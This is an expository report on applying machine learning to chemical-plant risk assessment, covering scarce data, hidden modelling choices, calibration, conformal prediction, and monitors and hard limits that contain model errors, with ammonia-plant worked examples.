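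Old records also lose value when the plant or its software changes. Zhao and colleagues calculated the loss for a vehicle that had driven 69 million miles without a death before a software update. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, all the old evidence carries over. If they are 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million further miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the original version needed, because the assessors no longer have independent grounds for expecting it to be very safe. A plant that retrains its model every year would have to argue each time that the new version is no worse.

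### Getting more out of scarce data

A model still produces a prediction where it has no examples. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that such a prediction depends entirely on the type of function the developer allowed the model to learn. They recommend that a person examine rare combinations of inputs whenever there is time. Developers can instead fill the gaps in the data in several ways, but each requires an additional assumption.

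Near misses are the most obvious source of data. The frequency of an accident equals the frequency of near misses multiplied by the share that turn into accidents. If a company's depots overfill six tanks a year and one overfill in 1,000 causes an explosion, the company can expect an explosion about once in 167 years. Better reporting makes the count of overfills more accurate, but it does not improve the estimate of how many lead to explosions, which the analysts at Buncefield got wrong. This method also assumes that near misses have the same causes as the accident. Tewari and Paiva's model uses real near-miss reports but covers only everyday injuries, so it does not test this assumption for major accidents.

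**Pooling data** could supply the 300 precursors in ten years, if 300 plants had one each. But a pooled estimate can be wrong for every plant in the pool. Suppose 270 plants have shut-off valves that fail once in 1,000 demands, and 30 have poorly maintained ones that fail once in 10. The average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109,

or about one in 92. This is eleven times too high for the good plants and nine times too low for the dangerous ones. A model can separate the groups only if the companies record maintenance in comparable ways. Federated learning keeps each company's records private, but this makes it harder to find out that two companies mean different things by "failure". Pooling also cannot supply events that hardly ever happen anywhere, and even MHIDAS has very few of the deadliest accidents.

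**Transfer learning** adapts a model trained where data are plentiful for use where they are scarce. It assumes that the relationships the model learned also hold in the new setting. The vibration of a failing pump bearing may look much the same in a refinery and an ammonia plant, but corrosion may differ. The 2023 study by Tamascelli, Paltrinieri and Cozzani tested transfer learning on real accidents, which gives better evidence than a simulation would. But its models predicted only how severe an accident would be, so the result does not show that warnings of an accident would transfer equally well.

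**Simulated faults** can provide as many examples as a developer wants. A common test bed is the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a chemical plant that engineers published in 1993 with 20 preset disturbances. Researchers can use it to compare methods on the same faults, but a high score shows only that a method recognises the disturbances programmed into the model. A simulator must also be accurate in abnormal conditions, where engineers have the fewest measurements to check it against. The Yokkaichi controller shows that training in a simulator can work in a real plant, but its task was to keep a column running normally. Operators could compare its behaviour with theirs every day, which is impossible for a rupture that the plant has never had.

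**Building in physics** reduces the number of examples a model needs. For a tank, a developer can penalise the model during training both for missing the measured level and for breaking the rule that liquid does not appear or vanish:

total error = Σ (L − M)² + w × Σ (ΔL − (inflow − outflow)/area)².

Here L is the predicted level, M is the measured level, ΔL is the predicted change in level per hour, and w sets the weight of the physical rule. A model trained this way is less likely to make absurd predictions where data are scarce, but the method assumes that the equation includes everything important. The equation omits leaks, for example, so a large w could make the model more likely to treat the first sign of a leak as noise. Similarly, even a correct equation for petrol evaporating from a pool would have been misleading at Buncefield, where the petrol fell as droplets. Tests on a simulator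 can miss such errors, because the simulator may use the same equations as the model.

These methods are much easier to justify for faults that occur often. Strigini (2025) told a workshop that setting out a formal argument can expose an outlandish claim and show that a more modest version might be provable. A claim about detecting stuck gauges is a good candidate for such a version. Even if gauges elsewhere stuck only a tenth as often as the one at Buncefield, 250 of them would stick about 350 times in little more than three months. If a model caught every one of these failures, and the gauges failed independently, engineers could claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one such failure in 100. They could then connect its warning to a valve that stops the flow, without estimating the chance of an explosion.

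## What do modelling choices conceal?

Two teams can train models on the same accident records and get different predictions, because the records don't determine how to sort the accidents, what to leave out or how much a mistake matters. Suppose a manager at the ammonia unit uses a model to assess a possible pipe leak, and it predicts that the leak would kill nobody. The manager sees only the prediction and perhaps a probability, not the developers' choices of which records to use, whose labels to trust, which features and categories to keep, what type of model to train, how to penalise its errors during training and where to set the decision threshold.

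### Records, categories and labels

MHIDAS, the database behind the severity predictions, was compiled from public sources, and newspapers are far more likely to report a release that kills people than one that harms no one. Suppose such a database contains 1,000 releases of some substance, 100 of them deadly. A model trained on it would learn that about 10% of releases kill. But if the public sources covered every deadly release and only one in five of the others, there were really 4,500 nonfatal releases, and the true share is 100 / 4,600, or about 2%.

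Developers then decide which features to keep. The models in Paltrinieri's chapter in Le Coze and Antonsen used only the fields that the MHIDAS database fills with set keywords, which excluded the fields for the tonnes released and the location. A leak of one tonne in open country and a leak of 100 tonnes beside a town could therefore have identical inputs. This may be one reason the models found so few of the deadly releases, though Paltrinieri did not test it.

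More seriously, the categories can conceal how deadly a release could be. The models sort releases into those with no deaths, 1 to 10 deaths and 10 to 100 deaths. These categories overlap at ten deaths and leave out releases that killed more than 100 people. Yet the records run from 1916 to 1992, a period that includes the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. If developers exclude such accidents, the model cannot learn from them. If they put them in the top category, a manager will see a prediction of 10 to 100 deaths for a release that could kill far more.

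Developers have a practical reason to stop at 100 deaths, since they have few examples of much deadlier accidents. The 2022 study by Tamascelli and colleagues added a class for more than 1,000 deaths and had only five accidents to put in it. But a manager who sees only the output cannot tell whether worse accidents are impossible or the developers had too few examples of them.

Nobody can count a level of risk the way they can count the deaths in an accident record. Paltrinieri notes that people define risk subjectively, so experts have to supervise the labelling. The simulated data in the drilling rig study came partly from expert judgement, and a model trained on such data learns that judgement. Suppose an expert believes that halving the operators' simulator training raises the frequency of wellhead damage by 10%, when the true figure is 50%. The simulated records will reflect the 10%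 figure, and the model will learn it and appear accurate when tested on held-out simulated records.

When a model is trained and tested on an expert's labels, its score measures how well it has copied the expert. Such a model can still be useful, because software can apply a scarce expert's judgement every night, but it provides no independent check on that judgement. Similarly, if analysts use hand-built weights to calculate the training labels, a model meant to replace those weights still depends on them, and fewer people will think to question them.

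### Why every model needs assumptions

The type of model determines what it predicts for cases unlike its training examples. A neural network can learn dangerous combinations of readings that a linear model misses, but with few examples it may also learn combinations that only looked dangerous by chance.

No type of model is best for every problem. David Wolpert proved a version of this in 1996, which researchers call the no-free-lunch theorem for learning. He showed that all learning methods have the same average error rate on cases outside their training data if every possible relationship between features and labels is counted equally.

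Suppose engineers record three warning signs as present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and the plant's records show whether six of them lead to a leak. The other two have never occurred. Each could lead to a leak or not, so there are four possible answers for the pair. Any model's predictions will be right about both combinations under one of these answers, right about one under two of them, and wrong about both under the last. If all four answers are equally likely, the model will on average be right about one of the two combinations, which is no better than tossing a coin. This is true of a linear model, a neural network and even a rule that predicts the opposite of what the records suggest.

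To do better, the model needs an assumption. Engineers might assume that an extra warning sign never makes a leak less likely. If high pressure and a failed valve test together led to a leak, the model would also predict a leak when those two signs appear with low flow. The assumption is sensible but could be wrong, because low flow might mean the pipe is nearly empty.

The theorem therefore shows that assumptions are unavoidable, but not that they are bad. Models can still differ in how well they work in practice, because real plants don't follow every conceivable relationship with equal probability. For example, a vessel at 40.1 bar behaves much like one at 40 bar, and a method built on this assumption will usually perform better than one without it.

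Paltrinieri uses the saying "there ain't no such thing as a free lunch" to make the point that a more flexible model usually brings extra assumptions. That may be true, but it does not follow from the no-free-lunch theorem, which treats flexible and simple models alike. The theorem also covers any human rule for judging new cases from old ones, so an engineer's rule of thumb needs assumptions as much as a neural network does.

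### Models with equal test scores

Even after developers have chosen the data and the type of model, training can produce many different models with the same test score, a problem called underspecification. Suppose every pump failure in a plant's records came after a rise in both vibration and bearing temperature. One model learns to rely on vibration and another on temperature, and each detects 95 of 100 held-out failures. The plant then improves the bearings' cooling, so they stay cool even when a pump is about to fail. The model that relies on vibration still works, but the other now misses most failures. Developers could not have told from the test scores which model would keep working after this distribution shift.

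The standard reference, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), describes sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The models did about equally well on ordinary tests, but their results diverged on tests designed to resemble difficult conditions of use. In one of these tests, the models looked for eye disease in photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

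In his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Safety through Machine Learning Applications*, Freek Jacobs (2018) simulated a fault-detection task based on a Dutch railway case. The type of model, the number of features, the amount of data and the performance measure changed the balance between false alarms and misses. Models that performed equally well overall could differ in this balance, so Jacobs proposed a measure that shows it explicitly.

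Later researchers have also studied cases in which equally accurate models give different predictions for the same case, a problem they call predictive multiplicity. Models developed since 2020 do not remove the difficulty in the pump example, because the plant's records do not show which of the two signs matters. More varied records, such as those from pumps that already have better cooling, could show it, and so could an engineer who understands how bearings fail.

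### Putting a price on mistakes

During training, a loss function gives each error a penalty, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make the total penalty small. The choice of penalty can change a prediction a great deal. Suppose that nine of ten past leaks from one type of pipe released one tonne each, the tenth released 91 tonnes, and the features don't distinguish the tenth leak from the others. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best single prediction is the mean, 10 tonnes. If the penalty is the absolute size of the error, the best prediction is the median, one tonne. An emergency planner would prepare very differently for these two predictions, although both come from the same data.

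When a model predicts a probability, the people who use it must also decide how high that probability must be before they act. As with flagging deadly releases, they should act when it exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / 1,001, or about 0.001. They should act on warnings at that level even though about 999 of every 1,000 will be false.

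This rule assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, the benefit of acting on a real warning falls from 1,000 to 500, and the threshold rises to 1 / 501, or about 0.002. Someone therefore has to estimate both how much harm an accident would cause and how much of it the response would prevent.

Developers can also build the same preference into the loss function. Suppose they make an error on a deadly release count k times as much as an error on any other. With enough data and a flexible model, this multiplies the odds that the model gives for a deadly release by k:

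q / (1 − q) = k × p / (1 − p),

where p is the real probability and q is the model's output. With k = 1,000, a real probability of 0.001 becomes an output of about 0.5. The threshold then looks like an ordinary 0.5, and nothing on the screen shows that the developers treated a miss as 1,000 times worse than a false alarm. If a safety manager who doesn't know this lowers the threshold to 0.001 out of caution, the system will flag anything with a real probability above about one in a million.

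The formula gives the right threshold only for someone who accepts the costs used in it. If a false alarm costs a company €10,000 for an inspection and a missed leak costs it €1 million in repairs and lost production, the threshold is about 0.01. If the leak would also kill ten neighbours, and the company counts each death as €3 million, the cost of a miss rises to €31 million and the threshold falls to about 0.0003. The pipe and the model are the same in both cases. The threshold falls because the company has included the deaths at a value it chose, and accident records can't show what the correct value is.

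People who agree on how much weight to give a missed accident may still disagree about how to add deaths together. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a Dutch criterion that limits the frequency of accidents killing N or more people to 0.001/N² per year. Accidents with ten or more deaths may happen at most once in 100,000 years, and those with 100 or more at most once in ten million years. Ten times as many deaths must therefore be 100 times as rare, which reflects a special aversion to large disasters. If missing an accident with ten deaths has a weight of 1,000, simple counting would give one with 100 deaths a weight of 10,000, but the same aversion would give it 100,000. The threshold for the larger accident would then be ten times lower than under simple counting. The Dutch authorities made that choice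 openly, but a developer who sets a threshold may make a similar one without noticing.

### When several teams analyse the same ammonia plant

Human risk analysts also make choices that their readers don't see, so none of this makes machine learning worse than human analysis. The European Commission has twice asked several expert teams to analyse the same ammonia storage site independently.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the earlier exercise to assess the uncertainties and encourage common methods. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that eleven teams took part between 1988 and 1990 and that their results differed greatly, but the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. At least one participant expected the settings to matter. CORDIS, the Commission's research project database, records that the consultancy Technica planned to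 run its risk program once with all the default options and once with more of the data prepared by hand. Default settings weakened Paltrinieri's test of the neural network, and they are evidently a problem for conventional risk software too.

The later exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and set out to find the causes. Its seven teams included Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the risk consultancy Det Norske Veritas and the Dutch research organisation TNO. The site they assessed had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, pipelines, and places to unload ships and trucks. Six teams estimated how often each accident in a set would happen, while the seventh counted the barriers that would have to fail for each one to happen.

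The organisers then noticed that the teams had assumed different basic facts about the plant, such as the length of pipe. They fixed some of these facts and asked for new estimates. Lauridsen and colleagues report both rounds, and the table compares the highest and lowest estimates for some of the accidents.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | After the teams agreed on basic facts |
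|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | about 6,800 | 44 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | about 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | about 1,400 | about 600 |
| Rupture of a pressurised storage tank | 26 | about 33 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | about 150 | about 3,100 |

Agreeing on the facts removed most of the teams' disagreement about pipes, but not about the other equipment. Disagreement about the truck's tank increased because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold. Lauridsen and colleagues write that the remaining spread was mostly within a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck's unloading arm, but their figures show that the spread for the ship's arm and the truck's tank also exceeded that range.

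One team produced most of the spread in the estimates for the truck's arm. It estimated one failure in about 480 years, while the lowest estimate was one in nearly seven million years. The first team had considered four causes: a broken arm, a truck moving during unloading, a defective flange and badly connected flanges. Published failure rates existed only for broken arms, so the analysts had to guess the rest, and those guesses accounted for most of the result. The organisers call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic, but it is not necessarily wrong. A team that used only the published rate would have left out other causes, such as a driver pulling away too soon.

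Nobody knows the true frequency, so the exercise could not show which team was closest. But at least one estimate for the truck's arm must have been wrong by more than a factor of 100, because the highest was 14,000 times the lowest. If every estimate had been within a factor of 100 of the truth, that ratio could have been at most 10,000.

The teams also disagreed about consequences, partly because they gave the same words different meanings. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed that 40% of the roof failed. These are labelling choices much like those in machine learning. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, the teams' estimates of the distance at which the gas could kill 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres,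 so a planner's decision about where to allow homes could depend on which team the plant had hired.

Still, all the teams identified the most important accidents, and the six that estimated frequencies largely agreed on which were most and least likely. This suggests that human-led analysis is more reliable for deciding which risks to examine first than for deciding whether a risk is below a limit. But the agreement depended partly on a shared method, because the team that counted barriers ranked the accidents very differently.

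*Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* describes a more recent exercise, run from 2021 to 2024, that covered only one part of the analysis. Twenty-one teams from North America and Europe used models to predict how ammonia spread in field trials from the 1980s and 1990s. Sensors had recorded the concentrations in those trials, so the organisers could check each prediction against a measurement, which was impossible in ASSURANCE. HSE (2022) lists five groups that independently ran Phast, a popular program for calculating the consequences of accidents. Comparing their results could show how much the predictions depend on the analyst rather than the program, although the groups used three different versions of it.

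Advocates of delegation can fairly use the ASSURANCE results against anyone who treats human analysis as a safe standard. But the teams probably disagreed more than they would in ordinary practice, since they visited the site only once and had little contact with its staff. The exercise also didn't test machine learning. A fair comparison would give several machine learning teams the same plant and records, and measure how far their predictions differed.

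Installing one model at every plant would remove this spread, but only by applying one team's choices everywhere. In ASSURANCE, the disagreement led the organisers to the hidden assumptions, and with only one model there would be no disagreement to investigate.

### What documentation and sensitivity analysis can expose

The estimates for the 10-inch pipe show how good documentation can expose differences in assumptions. An analyst can calculate rupture frequency by multiplying a failure rate per metre by the pipe's length and the share of the year it is in use. The teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, a 90-fold difference. One team counted the pipe as in use for 20 hours a year and others for all 8,760, a 438-fold difference. Together these two choices could change the result by a factor of about 39,000, more than the whole spread in the first round. The problem was easy to see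 once the organisers had listed the assumptions side by side.

Lauridsen and colleagues want analysts to state their assumptions clearly in the safety report so that the authorities can check them, but admit that a complete list is difficult to produce. A sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes one assumption at a time and recalculates, shows which assumptions matter most, but analysts tend to vary only those they already doubt. An earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems found that the error ranges given by individual teams were much narrower than the differences between teams, so an independent second analysis can reveal more than a careful error range from the first.

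Documentation for a machine learning model can cover the source of the records, the excluded fields, the definitions of the labels and categories, the loss function and the threshold. A reader could then see at once that the MHIDAS models had no category above 100 deaths. But the documentation would not show what a neural network had learned from the remaining data, because no one can interpret its thousands of weights as they would a pipe length.

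Developers can explore this by retraining. They might train 20 models that differ only in their random starting numbers, then run them all on the same leak. If 11 predict deaths and nine do not, the training data do not determine the answer, and the manager should not rely on whichever model the developers happened to install. Developers can also change the categories, use a different type of model or, in the rig study, simulate the data again from another expert's beliefs. Machine learning is easier to check than human analysis in this respect, because retraining 20 models may take a night, while hiring 20 teams of analysts is impractical.

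Agreement among the 20 models is much weaker evidence, because they share the same records, labels and features. If none of them is given the number of tonnes that would escape, all 20 may be wrong about a large leak. Human teams can share a mistake too, and some of the ASSURANCE teams took failure rates from the same published sources. But the teams could still notice different things about the plant, and one thought of trucks moving during unloading.

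Sensitivity analysis can also show when a decision depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, although it cannot show which ratio is right. Suppose managers disagree about whether a miss is 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times as bad. The thresholds for action are then about 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. A leak with a probability of 0.02 calls for action under all three, and one with a probability of 0.00005 under none. The managers need to settle their disagreement only for leaks with probabilities in between, provided the model's probabilities are accurate enough to identify those leaks.

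## Can wrong predictions be detected and contained?

A manager who acts on every leak with a predicted probability above 0.001 relies on the model's probabilities being right. If leaks with a predicted probability of 0.0005 actually happen one time in 50, the manager will follow the rule and ignore a serious danger. Engineers can try to expose such errors by having the system report its uncertainty. They can also design the plant so that an error does little harm even if it goes unnoticed.

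### Calibration and disagreement between models

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Of all the alarms to which it gives a 20% chance of returning, about 20% should return. Developers check this by grouping held-out cases by predicted probability and counting the outcomes. Here are some invented results for 1,000 alarms:

| Predicted probability of returning | Alarms | Share that returned |
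|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.6 |

The average gap between prediction and outcome, weighted by the number of alarms, is

(800 × 0.025 + 150 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.3) / 1,000 = 0.05.

The gap is 30 percentage points, rather than five, for the alarms the model rates most likely to return. A plant is most likely to leave these confident predictions to the software, so the five-point figure may make the gap sound more acceptable than it is.

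Developers can correct this with a further rule, fitted to held-out data, that converts an output of 0.9 into 0.6. The correction needs many events. If a model gives 1,000 cases a probability of 1% each, engineers should expect ten events, but chance alone could produce from four to 16. So 1,000 cases are too few to distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 0.5% or 1.5%. Calibration also doesn't make a model useful. In the table, 18% of alarms returned, so a model that gave every alarm a probability of 18% would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't separate the alarms that return from those that don't.

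Adelard advises against treating a model's confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. Developers calculate these values in several ways, for example from the strength of the output signal or from how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The advice is sound for unchecked values, but it seems too strict for a model that engineers have calibrated on thousands of recent, similar cases, although that calibration holds only while conditions stay similar.

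Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task, is another sign of uncertainty. Suppose five models estimate the probability that an alarm signals a leak. For one alarm, all five give 0.5. For another, they give 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, which also averages 0.5. The agreement on 0.5 for the first alarm suggests aleatory uncertainty. For the second, the training data were not enough to determine the answer, so the uncertainty is largely epistemic and an inspection might remove it.

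Agreement between models is less informative than disagreement, because the models usually share training data. Adelard notes that developers can make the models differ somewhat by changing the order of the training data or using different subsets, but that the effect is unpredictable and they have to repeat the tests on every version.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction. The range has a stated coverage, the share of such ranges that contain the true value in the long run. The method works with any model and doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve.

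Suppose a model predicts the pressure in the ammonia vessel one hour ahead, and engineers want 95% coverage. They run the trained model on 199 past hours that it has not seen, sort the errors by size from smallest to largest, and take the 190th. If that error is 0.8 bar and the model next predicts 12 bar, the system reports a range of 11.2 to 12.8 bar.

The choice of the 190th error follows from a rule given in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026):

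k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈200 × 0.95⌉ = 190.

Here n is the number of calibration cases, α is the share of misses the engineers accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. Adding the new hour's error to the 199 calibration errors makes 200. If the new hour is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The range contains the true pressure when the new error is no larger than the 190th calibration error, which is true for 190 of the 200 ranks, or 95% of the time.

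This is an average over all the sets of 199 hours that the engineers might have collected. With the particular set they have, the true coverage will usually be somewhere between 92% and 98%. The guarantee also doesn't limit the width of the range. With a poor model, the range might have to run from 5 to 19 bar to reach 95% coverage, which would be too wide to be of much use.

High coverage requires many cases. For 99.9% coverage, the rule would require the 200th smallest of 199 errors, which does not exist. The engineers would need at least 999 cases, and with exactly 999 the range would depend on the single largest error. The method is therefore limited by the same shortage of data as any other attempt to support a claim about rare failures.

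### Where the coverage guarantee fails

Suppose the vessel runs steadily for 95% of the hours and is starting up in the other 5%. The ranges might contain the true pressure in 98% of steady hours but only 38% of start-up hours. The overall coverage is then

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.38 = 0.95,

exactly as promised, although the ranges are wrong in 62 of every 100 start-up hours, when the operator may need them most.

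*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how coverage falls below its target if difficult cases become more common and rises above it if easy ones do. In this example, coverage would fall to 68% if the plant began to spend half its time starting up, even if nothing about either kind of hour changed.

Engineers can calibrate predictions for start-ups separately, which takes at least 19 start-up cases for 95% coverage. They cannot do this for an upset that the plant has never had, or one that nobody has thought to treat as a separate category.

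Engineers can also give some calibration cases more weight than others. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) summarises two ways to do this, one of which gives more weight to cases that resemble current conditions, such as start-ups if those have become common. This method restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the relationship between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same. Deposits on a level sensor change that relationship, and no weighting of cases from the clean sensor will correct for the change.

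In the other version, engineers give more weight to recent errors, which preserves approximate coverage if the drift is limited. But this method requires them to learn the true outcomes quickly. They know within an hour whether a pressure forecast was right, while a forecast of corrosion under insulation may go unchecked for ten years.

Coverage can fall sharply in practice. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested conformal prediction on eight classification tasks, using supply-chain records from before and during the disruption caused by COVID-19. Although all eight tasks went through the same change at the same time, coverage fell by less than 1% in some and by more than 70% in others.

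Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but the strength of their signals barely correlated with the loss of coverage (at most 0.19). Even when an alarm is correct, engineers may therefore be unable to tell from it whether the model has become useless. In the worst tasks, the models became more confident as they gave wrong answers.

The paper proposes heavy dependence on a single input as a warning sign that developers can check for before installing a model. This fits the example of the pump model, which relied on bearing temperature and failed when the cooling improved. But eight tasks from one set of records are a small sample, and supply chains differ from chemical plants. The result shows that coverage can fall sharply, but not how often this would happen with equipment faults. A closer test would calibrate a model on the ammonia unit's alarms from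 August 2017 and measure its coverage during the September outage.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A system that can identify its doubtful cases can act on the clear ones and pass the rest to a person, which is called referral. For a yes-or-no question, conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a range. If the set for an alarm contains only "chattering", the system can act. If it contains both "chattering" and "not chattering", the alarm goes to the operator.

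Suppose a model handles 1,000 alarms. It is confident about 900 and gets 1% of those wrong, and it is doubtful about the other 100 and gets 30% of those wrong. If the model decides every alarm itself, it makes 9 + 30 = 39 errors. If it refers the 100 doubtful alarms to an operator who gets 90 right, the total falls to 9 + 10 = 19. Operators may not decide that well, and even a perfect operator would not correct the nine errors among the alarms that the model never referred.

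Referral also takes the operator's time. If the system refers 100 of 1,000 alarms a day, the operator gets about four referrals an hour, while guidance recommends no more than about six alarms an hour in total. During an upset, more cases are likely to look doubtful, so referrals would increase just when the operator has least time for them. It helps if the system has a safe default for cases that nobody answers. Adelard gives the example of a face-recognition lock, which developers can tune to refuse entry when its confidence in a match is low.

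Referral fails completely when a model is confidently wrong. Leaking ammonia evaporates and chills the pipework around it, so a developer might train a model to recognise leaks from the temperature T beside a pipe. Suppose the model learns that the probability p of there being no leak follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.5 × (T + 5),

with T in degrees Celsius. At −5°C the model gives a 50% chance of a leak, and the system refers the case. At 5°C it is 99.3% sure that there is no leak.

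If the sensor's wiring fails and the reading jumps to 60°C, the formula gives a probability of a leak below one in 100 trillion. The model's confidence is higher than ever, but the reading contains no information about the pipe, which may be leaking badly. A rule that refers every case below 99% confidence does not refer this case or any later one from the same sensor. A manager who tracks the number of referrals might conclude that the model had improved.

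An ensemble of similar models would probably all predict no leak, because each would have learned to associate higher temperatures with safety. But a rule that rejects any reading above 50°C would catch the fault immediately, because the pipe never gets that hot. Checks outside the model can therefore detect errors that the model makes with high confidence.

### Three ways to justify a component that can fail

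Adelard thinks engineers are very unlikely to gain enough confidence in an AI component by itself, so the safety argument has to cover the whole system around it. Adelard sets out three claims engineers can make, and says one system may need different claims for different hazards.

The simplest claim is that a failure is tolerable. Engineers show that no output of the model, however wrong, leads to danger, so the plant can operate safely without detecting errors. Adelard points out that a random number generator could pass the same test, so engineers also have to show that the model does the job better than conventional equipment would.

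Engineers can instead claim that the model could cause danger but that other parts of the system, whether automatic devices or people, would prevent it. Adelard warns that human supervision works only if the supervisors can recognise the problem and bring the plant to a safe state in time.

The most difficult claim to support is that the model removes greater risks than it adds. British safety law requires companies to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, and a model might help with this by taking over a dangerous job. Suppose a drone with an image-recognition model replaces five inspections a year in a confined pipe trench, each with a one in 10,000 chance of killing the inspector. That saves

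5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005 deaths per year.

The ammonia leak in the earlier example happens once in 200,000 years and kills ten people, an average of 0.00005 deaths per year. If the model overlooks corrosion that an inspector would have found, and the leak becomes ten times as frequent, the average rises to 0.0005. This increase of 0.00045 cancels nearly all the benefit. Risk also shifts from inspectors to the people in the occupied building. The claim therefore depends on how much corrosion the model misses, which may be hard to measure, and on whether shifting the risk is fair.

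### Monitors and their limits

Adelard describes three types of monitor that can watch a model and intervene.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example in the ammonia unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The model's inputs | Rejecting a pipe temperature of 60°C | Normal conditions can be hard to define |
| Health | The model's internal state | Noticing that an ensemble disagrees | It usually depends on the model it checks |
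| Behaviour | The model's outputs | Blocking a flow above a fixed limit | Tight limits remove much of the model's benefit |

Environment monitors matter because, as the National Academies note, a safety argument depends on the assumption that the system operates in conditions like those its designers considered. Monitors need to check readings in combination as well as separately. For example, a monitor that accepts any temperature from 20 to 40°C and any pressure from 8 to 16 bar in a vessel of liquid ammonia will accept 20°C together with 15 bar. But pure ammonia at 20°C has a vapour pressure of about 8.6 bar, so this combination suggests a faulty sensor or another gas in the vessel.

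Engineers can write a rule for ammonia because its physics is well known, but a rule for when a camera image is good enough to use is much harder to write. Developers can train a second model to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but it learns what is familiar from the same training data. Adelard concludes that engineers should not rely heavily on such monitors and suggests changing the surroundings instead, for example by installing more lamps. Engineers could also restrict a model to inputs they have tested it on, but they would then lose much of its ability to deal with new cases.

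Health monitors that track a model's confidence can miss failures. The leak model's confidence was extremely high after the temperature sensor failed, so such a monitor would not have detected the problem.

Behaviour monitors don't need to identify the cause of an error, but their limits are hard to set, because shutting down an ammonia plant keeps it safe but also stops production. The limits can be looser where conventional software can check each of a model's proposals before anyone uses it. If a model suggests 100 designs for a pipe support and a reliable calculation rejects 99, the remaining design may still be useful. Checking a sequence of control actions on a simulator is riskier, because the simulator may be least accurate in abnormal conditions.

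Every monitor also needs a fallback for when it finds a problem. Adelard doubts that a conventional system can take over the model's task, since companies generally use AI for tasks that conventional software cannot do. If it can't, the plant has to go to a safe state or hand control to a person.

Others who work on industrial AI also favour containment. Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the Norwegian risk company DNV, argues in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026) that industry cannot wait for error-free AI and should build systems that tolerate its failures. In his example, an autonomous ship misreads its surroundings and chooses a dangerous course, and the rest of the system must notice and correct the mistake. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture the German institute developed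 for Hitachi to let AI control industrial robots safely.

### A flow with hard limits

A worked example shows how much containment can achieve. Liquid ammonia leaves a vessel at 20 cubic metres an hour, and a model adjusts the inflow to save energy. The vessel has a floor area of 10 square metres, and the normal level is 2 metres. The alarm sounds at 2.5 metres, the safety instrumented system stops the inflow at 2.8 metres, and the vessel is full at 3.5 metres.

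Engineers fit a mechanical stop that limits flow through the inlet valve to 22 cubic metres an hour. The worst the model can then do is hold the valve against the stop. Two cubic metres an hour accumulate in the vessel, and the level rises by 2/10 = 0.2 metres an hour. Suppose that without the stop, the open valve would pass 60 cubic metres an hour.

| | With the stop | Without the stop |
|---|---|---|
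| Level rises by | 0.2 m per hour | 4 m per hour |
| Time from normal level to alarm | 2.5 hours | 7.5 minutes |
| Time from alarm to automatic shutdown | 1.5 hours | 4.5 minutes |
| Time from shutdown level to full | 3.5 hours | 10.5 minutes |

The stop gives the operator an hour and a half to respond before the shutdown acts, and it works even if nobody knows why the model went wrong. But it limits only the model's errors. If the outlet pump fails while the valve is against the stop, the level rises by 2.2 metres an hour and the alarm sounds after about 14 minutes. Engineers have to check the limit against such events too. They also need to set a minimum flow, or the model could drain the vessel.

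Now suppose the model is very bad and drives the level up once a month. A separate conventional controller should reset the flow. If it fails, the operator should respond to the alarm, and if that fails too, the shutdown should act. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, lists typical failure probabilities of one in 100 for a control loop and one in ten for an operator's response to an alarm. (Wen calls ordinary control systems "AI", so these figures don't describe machine learning.) If the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands, the vessel overfills

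12 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000012 times per year,

or about once in 83,000 years.

This also makes the model much easier to test. Engineers only need to show that it drives the level up less than once a month. Three months without such a failure would support that with 95% confidence. If the model were the only protection, they would have to show directly that it fails less than once in 83,000 years, which would take about 250,000 years of failure-free operation.

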